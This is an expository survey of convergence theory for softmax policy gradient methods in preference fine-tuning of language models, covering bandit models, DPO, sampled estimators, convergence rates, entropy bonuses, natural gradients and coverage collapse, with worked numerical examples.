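# Convergence of softmax policy gradient methods with sampled responses in preference optimisation

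## The bandit model of preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers sample responses from the model, have people or a program score or compare them, and change the model's parameters in small steps to make highly rated responses more probable. Each step follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Convergence theory studies whether these steps lead the model to give the best response available to it, and how many steps or samples that takes.

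Real language models are too complicated to prove much about convergence directly, so theorists study a simpler model called a bandit. A player chooses among several arms, as on a row of slot machines. Each arm has its own average reward, which the player can learn only by pulling it. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) uses the standard translation, in which the prompt is the context in which the player acts and each possible response $y$ is an arm with mean reward $r(y)$ between 0 and 1. The paper then drops the prompt from the notation and proves its results for a single prompt. This loses little as long as the policy is a table, because the entries for different prompts never interact.

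The reward for a sampled response may vary around its mean, as when human raters disagree, but it is fixed when a program can check the answer. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) treats the latter case as a bandit in which a single reward is enough to determine whether the response was correct.

### Why a whole response counts as one arm

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of an $m$-token response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product:

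$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for preference fine-tuning, treats each token as an action and each unfinished response as a state. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares this token-level view with the bandit view, in which the whole response is one action with one reward. It notes that even in the token-level view, the reward applies to the entire response.

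*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) favours the bandit model because only complete responses receive a true reward, so it sees no need to model partial ones. In its experiments with Llama and Pythia models on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, treating the full response as a single action preserved performance. This is decent evidence that the approach works for training, but not that a language model's probabilities change during training as a bandit's do.

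### The softmax policy and its gradient

A policy is the probability distribution from which the model draws its response. In the tabular softmax policy each response has its own adjustable number, the logit $\theta_y$, and

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}.$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Finite logits give every response a positive probability. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) relies on this to ensure that training can reach any response at the start. The same property means that the policy can get closer to certainty about the best response but cannot reach it in a finite number of steps.

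The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Its gradient takes two lines. A small increase in the logit of response $a$ raises $\pi(a)$ at the rate $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers each other probability $\pi(b)$ at the rate $\pi(a)\pi(b)$. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a}=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-J\bigr).$$

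The gradient for a logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's current average reward. Each update multiplies this gradient by a learning rate $\eta$ and adds the result to the logit. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build their analysis on this formula and show that $J$ is not a concave function of the logits, even in this simple setting. The standard guarantee for gradient ascent on a smooth concave function therefore does not apply, and convergence needs its own proof.

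The factor $\pi(a)$ causes most of the trouble. An excellent response that the policy almost never gives has a gradient close to zero. A milder form of the effect appears with just three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0 and whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average reward is $0.2\times 1+0.5\times 0.8+0.3\times 0=0.6$. One exact step with learning rate 1 gives:

| Response | Reward | Probability | Gradient | Probability after the step |
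|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.212 |
| Second-best | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.542 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18 | 0.246 |

The step raises the average reward from 0.6 to about 0.646, but it also raises the probability of the second-best response relative to the best, from 2.5 times to about 2.55 times. The best response beats the average by twice as much (0.4 against 0.2) but has less than half the probability, so the product of the two is smaller. The gradient here is exact, so sampling noise is not the cause.

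### Comparisons, penalties and DPO

Human feedback often arrives as a choice between two responses and not as a number. The usual bridge from choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by modelling a judge who perceives each response's reward plus a random error and picks the response with the larger perceived reward. The formula follows if the errors are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution. In the three-response example, the judge prefers the best response to the second-best 55 percent of the time and to the worst 73 percent of the time. Because rewards are confined to the range from 0 to 1, 73 percent is the strongest preference possible between any two responses.

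The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change any preference. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the rewards themselves, but Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference response makes the fitted reward unique. The constant also does not affect which policy is best.

The assumption that a reward exists matters more, and some theorists do without it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) keeps the prompts and responses but drops the reward function. The solution is instead a Nash equilibrium of a game between policies, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

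Most fine-tuning methods also charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it: a learned reward model is accurate only near the text it was fitted on, and the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. This objective has an exact solution,

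$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

For the three responses, with their starting probabilities as the reference and $\beta=1$, the optimum puts about 0.28 on the best response, 0.57 on the second-best and 0.15 on the worst. The second-best response is still the most probable, which is correct for this objective. The best response becomes the most probable only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.22, and at $\beta=0.1$ it has probability of about 0.75. Compared with the reference, the optimum always improves the best response's odds against any worse one, whereas the plain gradient step above did not. Mei and colleagues study a similar objective that adds a bonus for spreading probability across responses. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, and its optimum also differs from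 always giving the best response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from reading the exact solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The term with $Z$ is hopeless to compute for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences in terms of the policy alone. Fitting it to a pair in which a rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ means minimising the DPO loss,

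$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

averaged over the pairs. No separate reward model is necessary. The exact solution above is still the target, provided the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the pairs give enough information about all the responses.

### Three ways sampled responses enter training

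The exact gradient runs over all responses, and for a language model nobody can list them. Training therefore works from responses actually drawn.

In the simplest arrangement the policy draws one response, receives a score and updates. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, analyses this version. If the draw is $A$ and the observed reward is $Y$, the logit of each response $a$ changes by

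$$\eta\,\bigl(\mathbf 1\{A=a\}-\pi(a)\bigr)\,Y,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{A=a\}$ is 1 for the response drawn and 0 for the rest. Take the three responses again, with learning rate 1 and no noise in the rewards. A fifth of the time the policy draws the best response, and the logits move by 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Half the time it draws the second-best, and they move by −0.16, 0.40 and −0.24. The rest of the time it draws the worst response, the reward is 0 and nothing moves. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these changes average to 0.08, 0.10 and −0.18, exactly the gradient in the table. No individual step looks anything like that average, though, and half of all steps push the best response's logit down.

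This is an old estimator called REINFORCE. A common refinement is to subtract a baseline from the reward before updating. Ahmadian and colleagues describe one such baseline, the moving average of past rewards. A baseline that does not depend on the current sampled response leaves the average update unchanged, and a well-chosen one reduces the variance of the updates.

The policy can also draw a group of responses to the same prompt, whose rewards then serve as baselines for each other. In the leave-one-out method, RLOO, Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the first gets the weight $1-0.533=0.467$, and the others get 0.2, 0.2 and −0.867. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, as *Part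 I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) describes. The same four responses then get weights of roughly 0.91, 0.39, 0.39 and −1.69. Because of the division, a group whose rewards differ only slightly produces weights as large as a group whose rewards differ widely.

The remaining arrangement, which DPO uses, is the compared pair. In the tabular model, one comparison moves only two logits, the winner's up and the loser's down by the same amount, whereas a single scored response with a non-zero reward moves all of them. The pairs can be sampled in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues draw both responses from the reference policy, collect the labels once and train on the fixed dataset. Shi and colleagues treat the sampler as part of the algorithm. Their sampler consists of two distributions, one for each response in the pair, which may change as the policy changes.

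### What "converges" can mean

Theorems in this field prove rather different things under one word, and it is easy to take a weak statement for a strong one.

Convergence in the limit means that the probability of the best response goes to 1 as the number of steps goes to infinity. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Small steps no more* for sampled gradients with any constant learning rate. Their result holds "almost surely", which means that the runs that fail to converge have total probability zero. Lattimore, summarising the result, adds the condition that there is a single best response. The theorem does not limit how many steps convergence takes, so a run could still spend a million steps favouring the second-best response.

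A convergence rate limits how many steps are needed to reach a given accuracy, usually by bounding the suboptimality gap, which is the best attainable expected reward minus the policy's own. In the example, the gap is 0.4 before the step and about 0.354 after it. Under sublinear convergence, the error shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ steps, so one more decimal place of accuracy takes ten times as many steps. Under linear convergence, each further decimal place takes the same number of extra steps. Quadratic convergence roughly squares a small error at every step, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001.

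Convergence rates include constants that can be very large. A guarantee's accuracy also has to be finer than the reward gap between the best response and the second-best, or the guarantee doesn't rule out a policy that never gives the best response. In the example, a policy that always gives the second-best response has a suboptimality gap of only 0.2, so it satisfies a guarantee of 0.25. Some guarantees cover only the average of the policies produced during training, not the final policy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* distinguishes between these two kinds of guarantee when it compares algorithms.

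Regret is the total reward lost during training, summing over all $n$ draws the difference between the best response's mean reward and that of the response drawn. A policy stuck on the second-best response would lose 0.2 on every draw. Lattimore proves that with $k$ responses and a small enough learning rate $\eta$, the expected regret grows no faster than a constant times $k\log(k)\log(n)/\eta$, so the average loss per draw shrinks towards zero. Because the bound is on expected regret, it allows a small share of runs to go wrong. The proof sets aside badly behaved runs with total probability at most $1/n$. Each has regret of at most $n$, so together they add at most 1 to the bound.

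With a KL penalty, the target is the penalised optimum $\pi^*$ rather than the policy that always chooses the best response. A policy's implied reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference. Shi and colleagues study how fast the difference between two responses' implied rewards converges to the true difference $r(y)-r(y')$, for every pair of responses. When the two differences match for every pair, the policy equals $\pi^*$. In the example with $\beta=1$, $\pi^*$ gives the best response a probability of only 28 percent and has a suboptimality gap of about 0.27. A fast rate of convergence to $\pi^*$ therefore cannot be compared directly with a slow rate of convergence to the best response.

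### What the model leaves out

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bandit analysis of training with inaccurate rewards, lists three simplifications: exact gradients, a single prompt, and logits that depend linearly on fixed features of each response. The tabular policy is even simpler because its logits are independent. A language model computes the probabilities of an enormous number of responses from shared parameters, so a step that favours one response shifts many others. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* lists these correlated actions, and a base model whose inner workings nobody can write down, among the reasons fine-tuning is harder than an ordinary bandit problem.

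## How fast exact gradients reach the best response

Computing the exact gradient is impractical for a language model, but analysing it shows which difficulties come from the softmax policy itself rather than from sampling.

### Why the objective is not concave

Two responses are enough to see the problem. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between the better response and the other one, and let $d=\theta_1-\theta_2$ be the difference between their logits. The expected reward is

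$$J=r_2+\Delta\,\sigma(d),$$

which traces an S-shaped curve as $d$ grows. The curve bends upwards while the better response has a probability below one half, and downwards after that. A concave function never bends upwards. Mei and colleagues make the same point with three responses, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. They take two sets of logits whose expected rewards average 0.5923. The logits halfway between them give only 0.5917, whereas a concave function would give at least the average.

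The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at both ends. This is harmless at the right end, because the policy already gives the better response almost every time. But the gradient is just as small at the left end, where the policy almost always gives the worse response, so a small gradient doesn't mean that training is nearly finished.

### Convergence in the limit

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) first proved, in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, that exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy still reaches the optimum. Their theorem covers problems with many states, where each action also affects the next state, and a bandit is the case with one state. For the three-response example, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the argument is short enough to give in full.

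With a small enough learning rate, every step raises the expected reward $J$. Since $J$ cannot exceed 1, it approaches a limit, and the gradient goes to zero. Each component of the gradient is $\pi(a)(r(a)-J)$, so the probability of any response whose reward differs from the limit must also go to zero. The limit must therefore equal one of the rewards, which are 1, 0.8 and 0. It cannot be 0 because $J$ starts at 0.6 and rises.

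Suppose the limit is 0.8. Then $J$ never exceeds 0.8, and since $J-0.8=0.2\,\pi(\text{best})-0.8\,\pi(\text{worst})$, the worst response's probability is always at least a quarter of the best response's. The best response's reward is above average at every step, so its logit only rises. For the second-best response's probability to approach 1, its logit must therefore go to infinity. The components of the gradient sum to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes, and the worst response's logit must go to minus infinity. The ratio of its probability to the best response's then goes to zero, which contradicts the lower bound of a quarter, so the limit is 1.

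The general proof by Agarwal and colleagues also uses the rising reward to show that logits diverge, which leads to a contradiction. It gives no bound on how long convergence takes. They conjectured that the time could be exponential in quantities such as the number of states. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a later proof that it is exponential in some multi-state problems.

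### From a limit to a rate

Mei and colleagues proved the missing convergence rate. Their proof requires an upper bound on the objective's curvature and a lower bound on the gradient's norm.

For the curvature, they show that the objective is smooth with a constant of at most 5/2. This means that for any two sets of logits $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$\bigl|J(\theta')-J(\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\bigr|\le \tfrac54\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^2 .$$

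Putting in a gradient step, $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla J(\theta)$, gives

$$J(\theta')-J(\theta)\ \ge\ \bigl(\eta-\tfrac54\eta^2\bigr)\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The factor in brackets is positive for any learning rate below 4/5 and reaches its maximum of 1/5 at $\eta=2/5$. In the three-response example, the squared length of the first gradient is 0.0488. A step with learning rate 2/5 must therefore raise the expected reward by at least 0.0098, and the actual increase is 0.019.

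For the size of the gradient, they use what they call a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. Inequalities of this type, named after the mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz, bound the gradient from below by the distance to the optimum. Here, with $a^*$ for the best response,

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|\ \ge\ \pi_\theta(a^*)\,\bigl(r(a^*)-J(\theta)\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because its right-hand side is the gradient's component for the best response, and a vector is at least as long as any of its components. A softmax policy with finite logits always gives the best response some probability, so the gradient cannot be zero while the policy is suboptimal, and the objective has no suboptimal local maxima.

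"Non-uniform" refers to the factor $\pi_\theta(a^*)$, which a better proof could not remove. Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the best response has probability 0.002 and the other two split the rest about equally, the suboptimality gap is 0.998 but the gradient has a length of only 0.0024.

Now write $\delta_t$ for the suboptimality gap at step $t$, and $c$ for the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. With $\eta=2/5$, the two bounds combine into

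$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2 .$$

Taking reciprocals shows that $1/\delta_t$ grows by at least $c^2/5$ per step, and so

$$\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

(The theorem as printed has $1/(c^2t)$, but the lemma behind it has the 5.)

The bound is useful only if $c$ is positive. The best response's probability is positive at every step and, by the earlier theorem, tends to 1, so its lowest value, $c$, is positive too. When several responses tie for best, a similar argument works with their combined probability. Ties matter for text, where many wordings can be equally good.

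### What the constant does

In the three-response example, the best response's probability rises from the first step on, so $c=0.2$ and the bound is $125/t$. This guarantees a gap below 0.1 after 1,250 steps, but the updates actually reach that gap in about 60.

With $c=0.001$ the bound becomes $5{,}000{,}000/t$, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes 50 million steps. For the first 5 million steps the bound exceeds 1, which tells us nothing because the suboptimality gap is at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This value of $c$ is not extreme, since a uniform start over 1,000 responses gives it. For a uniform start over $K$ responses, Mei and colleagues show that the best response's probability never falls, so $c=1/K$ and the bound is $5K^2/t$. From other starts, the best response's probability can fall before it rises, and $c$ can be far below its initial probability.

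### The rate by hand for two responses

The $1/t$ is not an artefact of the proof. With two responses, let $p=\sigma(d)$ be the probability of the better one. The suboptimality gap is $(1-p)\Delta$, so the better response's logit has gradient $p(1-p)\Delta$ and the other's has the negative of that. One step therefore increases the logit difference by

$$d_{t+1}-d_t=2\eta\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

Once the better response dominates, $p$ is close to 1 and $1-p$ is close to $e^{-d}$, so each step adds about $2\eta\Delta e^{-d}$. The quantity $e^d$ then grows by about $2\eta\Delta$ per step, which gives

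$$e^{d_t}\approx 2\eta\Delta t,\qquad d_t\approx\log(2\eta\Delta t),\qquad \delta_t\approx\Delta e^{-d_t}\approx\frac{1}{2\eta t}.$$

The logit difference grows logarithmically with time. Each extra decimal place of accuracy requires it to rise by $\log 10\approx 2.3$, and each such rise takes ten times as long as the last because the steps keep shrinking. With $\eta=0.4$, $\Delta=0.2$ and an even start, the formula predicts a gap of 0.00125 after 1,000 steps, while the more exact value is 0.0013.

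The reward gap $\Delta$ cancels out of the final formula, but it still determines when the formula starts to apply, because $2\eta\Delta t$ must be well above 1. Reaching that point takes a few dozen steps when $\Delta=0.2$ and many thousands when $\Delta=0.001$.

With more responses, the end of training is much the same. Once the expected reward exceeds the second-best reward, only the best response has a positive gradient. The components sum to zero, so the squared length of the whole gradient is between one and two times the square of the best response's component. That component approaches the suboptimality gap $\delta_t$. Each step then lowers the gap by between $\eta\delta_t^2$ and $2\eta\delta_t^2$, so the gap is eventually between $1/(2\eta t)$ and $1/(\eta t)$. These bounds don't depend on the number of responses or the starting probabilities. The large factor $5/c^2$ mostly bounds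 the time before this last phase begins. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* also finds two time scales in a related method, which fine-tunes a policy on its own responses weighted by their rewards.

Mei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. For any rewards between 0 and 1 and any learning rate up to 1,

$$\delta_t\ge\frac{\Delta^2}{6t}\quad\text{for large enough }t.$$

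The proof of the lower bound reverses the Łojasiewicz inequality. It shows that the gradient's length is at most $\sqrt2/\Delta$ times the suboptimality gap, so the gradient shrinks as the gap closes, which limits the progress of each step. The constants in the two bounds differ widely. In the three-response example, the upper bound is $125/t$ and the lower bound is about $0.007/t$. Mei and colleagues left reconciling the constants as an open problem. The order $1/t$ is nevertheless established, and Lu, Aghaei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs*, cite a later proof that it holds for every constant learning rate.

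### Larger steps

A growing learning rate can compensate for the shrinking steps. In the two-response calculation, a learning rate proportional to $1/\delta_t$ would make the logit difference grow by a roughly constant amount per step, and the suboptimality gap would fall by a constant factor. Lu and colleagues implement this idea with a line search, which starts with a large learning rate and reduces it until the step makes enough progress. A standard line search on the expected reward guarantees only a $1/t$ rate. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the suboptimality gap guarantees linear convergence, but it requires knowing the best attainable reward in advance, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge makes the method less practical.

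### Adding an entropy bonus

The bonus for spreading probability that Mei and colleagues study is the policy's entropy, multiplied by a strength $\tau$. The objective is still not concave, but its Łojasiewicz inequality is better: the gradient is at least a multiple of the square root of the error, not of the error itself. (The error here is the shortfall in the objective including the bonus.) A gradient step gains an amount proportional to the squared gradient, so each step now removes a fixed fraction of the error. The error shrinks at least as fast as

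$$e^{-2\tau\eta c'(t-1)},\qquad \eta\le 1/\tau,$$

where $c'$ is the lowest probability that any response has along the path, good or bad.

As with a KL penalty, though, the target moves: the optimum has probabilities proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$, and a weaker bonus brings it closer to the best response while making the worst response very improbable. Since $c'$ cannot exceed the smallest probability at the optimum, the guarantee gets worse just as the target gets better. For the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0:

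| Bonus strength $\tau$ | Best response's probability at the optimum | Suboptimality gap at the optimum | Fewest steps in which the bound can halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.243 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.058 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.024 | about 8,700 |

Linear convergence can therefore be slower than the term suggests. The last column shows only what the theorem guarantees, and real training may well be faster.

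To avoid the shifted target, one can train with the bonus until the best response is the most probable and then switch it off. Mei and colleagues prove that the second stage then has $c\ge 1/K$ for any starting policy. Their first stage takes on the order of $e^{1/\tau}$ steps, and its length depends on the reward gap, which is unknown in advance. Lu and colleagues lower the bonus in stages without knowing the gap. Under additional assumptions, they recover roughly the $1/t$ rate, so they do not prove that the bonus speeds up convergence. In their experiments, however, it makes training more robust to bad starting policies.

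Agarwal and colleagues use a harsher penalty, which grows without limit as any response's probability approaches zero, whereas entropy stays between 0 and $\log K$. Their penalty removes the dependence on $c$, but the resulting bound is $320K^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps for accuracy $\varepsilon$ in a bandit, and it applies to the best policy found along the way, not necessarily the last. For three responses and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 288,000 steps.

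A KL penalty towards a reference policy does not make the problem concave either, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026).

### Natural policy gradient

The factor $\pi(a)$ in the gradient comes from the softmax, and natural policy gradient removes it. The method multiplies the gradient by the (pseudo)inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the logits changes the policy's probabilities. In a bandit, the update becomes

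$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\eta\,\bigl(r(a)-J\bigr),$$

so a rare response moves as fast as a common one with the same reward. Subtracting $J$ from every logit has no effect on the policy, which means that the update simply multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and rescales. Optimisation theorists know the same rule as multiplicative weights, or as mirror ascent with KL divergence as the measure of distance. After $t$ steps,

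$$\pi_t(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta t\,r(a)}.$$

This policy is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with the starting policy as reference and $\beta=1/(\eta t)$, so natural gradient training passes through the solutions for weaker and weaker penalties.

The best response's odds against any other grow by a factor of at least $e^{\eta\Delta}$ per step, so convergence is linear. In the three-response example with $\eta=0.4$, the suboptimality gap falls below 0.1 after 13 steps, compared with about 60 for the ordinary gradient. A low starting probability for the best response also slows convergence far less than it does with the ordinary gradient, because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of that probability. If the best response starts at 0.001 and the second-best has the remaining probability, the two become equally likely after about 86 steps. *Reward-rate Policy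 Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) derives a similar exponential bound for its variant of the method.

A small reward gap $\Delta$ still slows convergence, because $e^{\eta\Delta}$ is then barely above 1. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't depend on the reward gap. If the policy starts out uniform, its suboptimality gap after $T$ steps is at most $\log K/(\eta T)+1/T$. With a learning rate of at least $\log K$, this is at most $2/T$ for any number of responses and any rewards between 0 and 1.

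The natural policy gradient update is harder to use outside the exact setting because it needs the reward of every response, including those the policy almost never gives. Lu and colleagues report that the method may fail to reach the optimum when rewards are sampled. Inverting the Fisher matrix also takes a lot of computation for large models.

### Replacing the softmax

Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, keep the ordinary gradient and change how logits become probabilities. Softmax is the answer to a small optimisation problem: choose the distribution with the highest average logit, minus its KL divergence from a reference. Labbi and colleagues put other divergences in place of KL and call the resulting maps $f$-softargmax. Their main example uses a Tsallis divergence, which has a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and gives

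$$\pi(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\bigl(1+(\alpha-1)(\theta_a-\mu)\bigr)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The gain comes from low-logit responses, which keep more of their probability than under softmax. A response whose logit lies 10 below $\mu$ has about 1/22,000 of its reference probability under softmax, compared with 1/36 when $\alpha=1/2$. Labbi and colleagues also penalise the policy with the same divergence, so the smallest probabilities at the optimum shrink only as a power of the penalty strength. With softmax and entropy they shrink exponentially, which caused the poor result in the last row of the table above.

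Labbi and colleagues' theorems cover sampled gradients in multi-state problems. With softmax and entropy, the number of samples in their bound grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. With the Tsallis version it grows polynomially, but the power is about 12 even at the best choice of $\alpha$, so each further decimal place of accuracy could take a trillion times as many samples. Both are upper bounds, so the difference between them may not reflect how the methods perform.

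Each update also takes more work, because the algorithm has to solve an equation numerically for $\mu$ to compute the policy and, after each step, raise any probability that has fallen too low. The best $\alpha$ depends on the desired accuracy. The experiments used a modified PPO on two tasks that don't involve language models, a noisy pole-balancing task and a grid with a single rewarded path. Values of $\alpha$ below 1 beat standard PPO, by a margin that increased with the noise or the size of the grid.

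## Why training can stall at a second-best response

The $5/(c^2t)$ guarantee for the ordinary gradient weakens as $c$, the best response's lowest probability during training, gets smaller. The best response's probability can fall a long way even while the average reward rises, because a good but suboptimal response can gain more from the early steps.

### How the second-best response pulls ahead

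Take three responses with rewards 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, and call their probabilities $p$, $q$ and $b$. The gradient for the best response's logit minus the gradient for the second-best's is

$$\Delta\,q\,(2p+b)\;-\;b\,(q-p).$$

The best response gains on the second-best when this expression is positive. The part with $\Delta$ comes from the reward gap and always favours the best response. The other part comes from the worst response. While the worst response is common, it keeps the average reward so low that both better responses are well above average, and the difference between their rewards hardly matters. Each of their logits then rises roughly in proportion to the response's probability, so the logit of the more common one rises faster.

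In the example with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 and probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expression is $0.07-0.09=-0.02$. With learning rate 1, the ratio of the second-best response's probability to the best response's peaks at 2.57 after two steps. By then the worst response's probability has fallen to 0.2, and the reward gap is enough to make the expression positive. The setback is harmless here because the gap is large and the worst response's probability falls quickly towards zero.

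It matters more once the second-best response has nearly all the probability. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for the best response to gain ground there:

$$\frac{p}{b}\;\ge\;\frac{r_2-r_3}{2\,(r_1-r_2)}.$$

With rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the best response has to be twice as probable as the worst. If the second-best reward is 0.99 instead of 0.8, the best response has to be about 50 times as probable as the worst.

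Even after the worst response's probability has become negligible, recovery is slow because the best response's gradient is multiplied by its own probability, $p$. With two responses left and $p$ small, each step lowers $1/p$ by about $2\eta\Delta$, so catching up takes about $1/(2\eta\Delta p)$ steps. For $\eta=0.4$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $p=0.001$, that is roughly 6,300 steps, compared with 86 for the natural gradient.

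### Bad starting points

Mei and colleagues illustrate the effect with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and two starting policies that both give the worst response a probability of 0.94. The first policy gives the best response 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, and training gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. The second policy swaps these two probabilities. The best response's probability falls at first, and Mei and Osband report that training takes over 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best response.

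Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, call this sensitivity to the starting point the "softmax gravity well". It suggests a simple explanation, that training is slow when the initial policy is poor. In the example above, even the favourable start gives the best response only one time in twenty. Preference fine-tuning starts from a model that developers have already trained at great expense, so one might hope it avoids the problem.

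### Coverage collapse from a good start

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues show that a good start is not enough. They measure a policy's quality by its coverage, meaning how readily it produces optimal responses. The coverage coefficient is the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{\text{probability that the policy gives an optimal response}},$$

so for a single prompt it is the expected number of draws before an optimal response appears. Smaller is better. Coverage collapse is a fall in the probability of optimal responses while the average reward still rises.

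Their theorem concerns a single prompt and a tabular softmax policy. For any accuracy $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct the following problem, in which $m$ is $1/\varepsilon$ rounded up:

| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | $1-3\varepsilon$ | 1/3 |
| Each of $m$ poor responses | 0 | $1/(2m)$ |

The coverage coefficient starts at 6. Training follows exact gradients with a constant learning rate $\eta\le 1/5$ and, optionally, a KL penalty of any strength towards the starting policy. Suppose that from step $T$ onwards the suboptimality gap stays at or below $\varepsilon$. Then at some earlier step the coverage coefficient $C$ satisfies

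$$\tfrac17\,e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}<C\le 3\,e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)},\qquad\text{and}\qquad T\ge\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\eta\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

In the notation of the theorem, $C$ grows to $\exp(\Theta(1/\sqrt\varepsilon))$, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The expected reward rises at every step of the collapse. Without a KL penalty the lower bound on training time is stronger:

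$$T\ge\frac{2}{315\,\eta}\,e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}.$$

The constants make the guarantee empty for moderate accuracies and enormous for fine ones. With $\eta=1/5$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Second-best reward | $C$ rises above | Steps needed, any KL penalty | Steps needed, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.7 (it starts at 6) | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 388 | about 680 | about $4\times10^{25}$ |
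| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | $10^{10}$ | about $6\times10^{10}$ | about $10^{270}$ |

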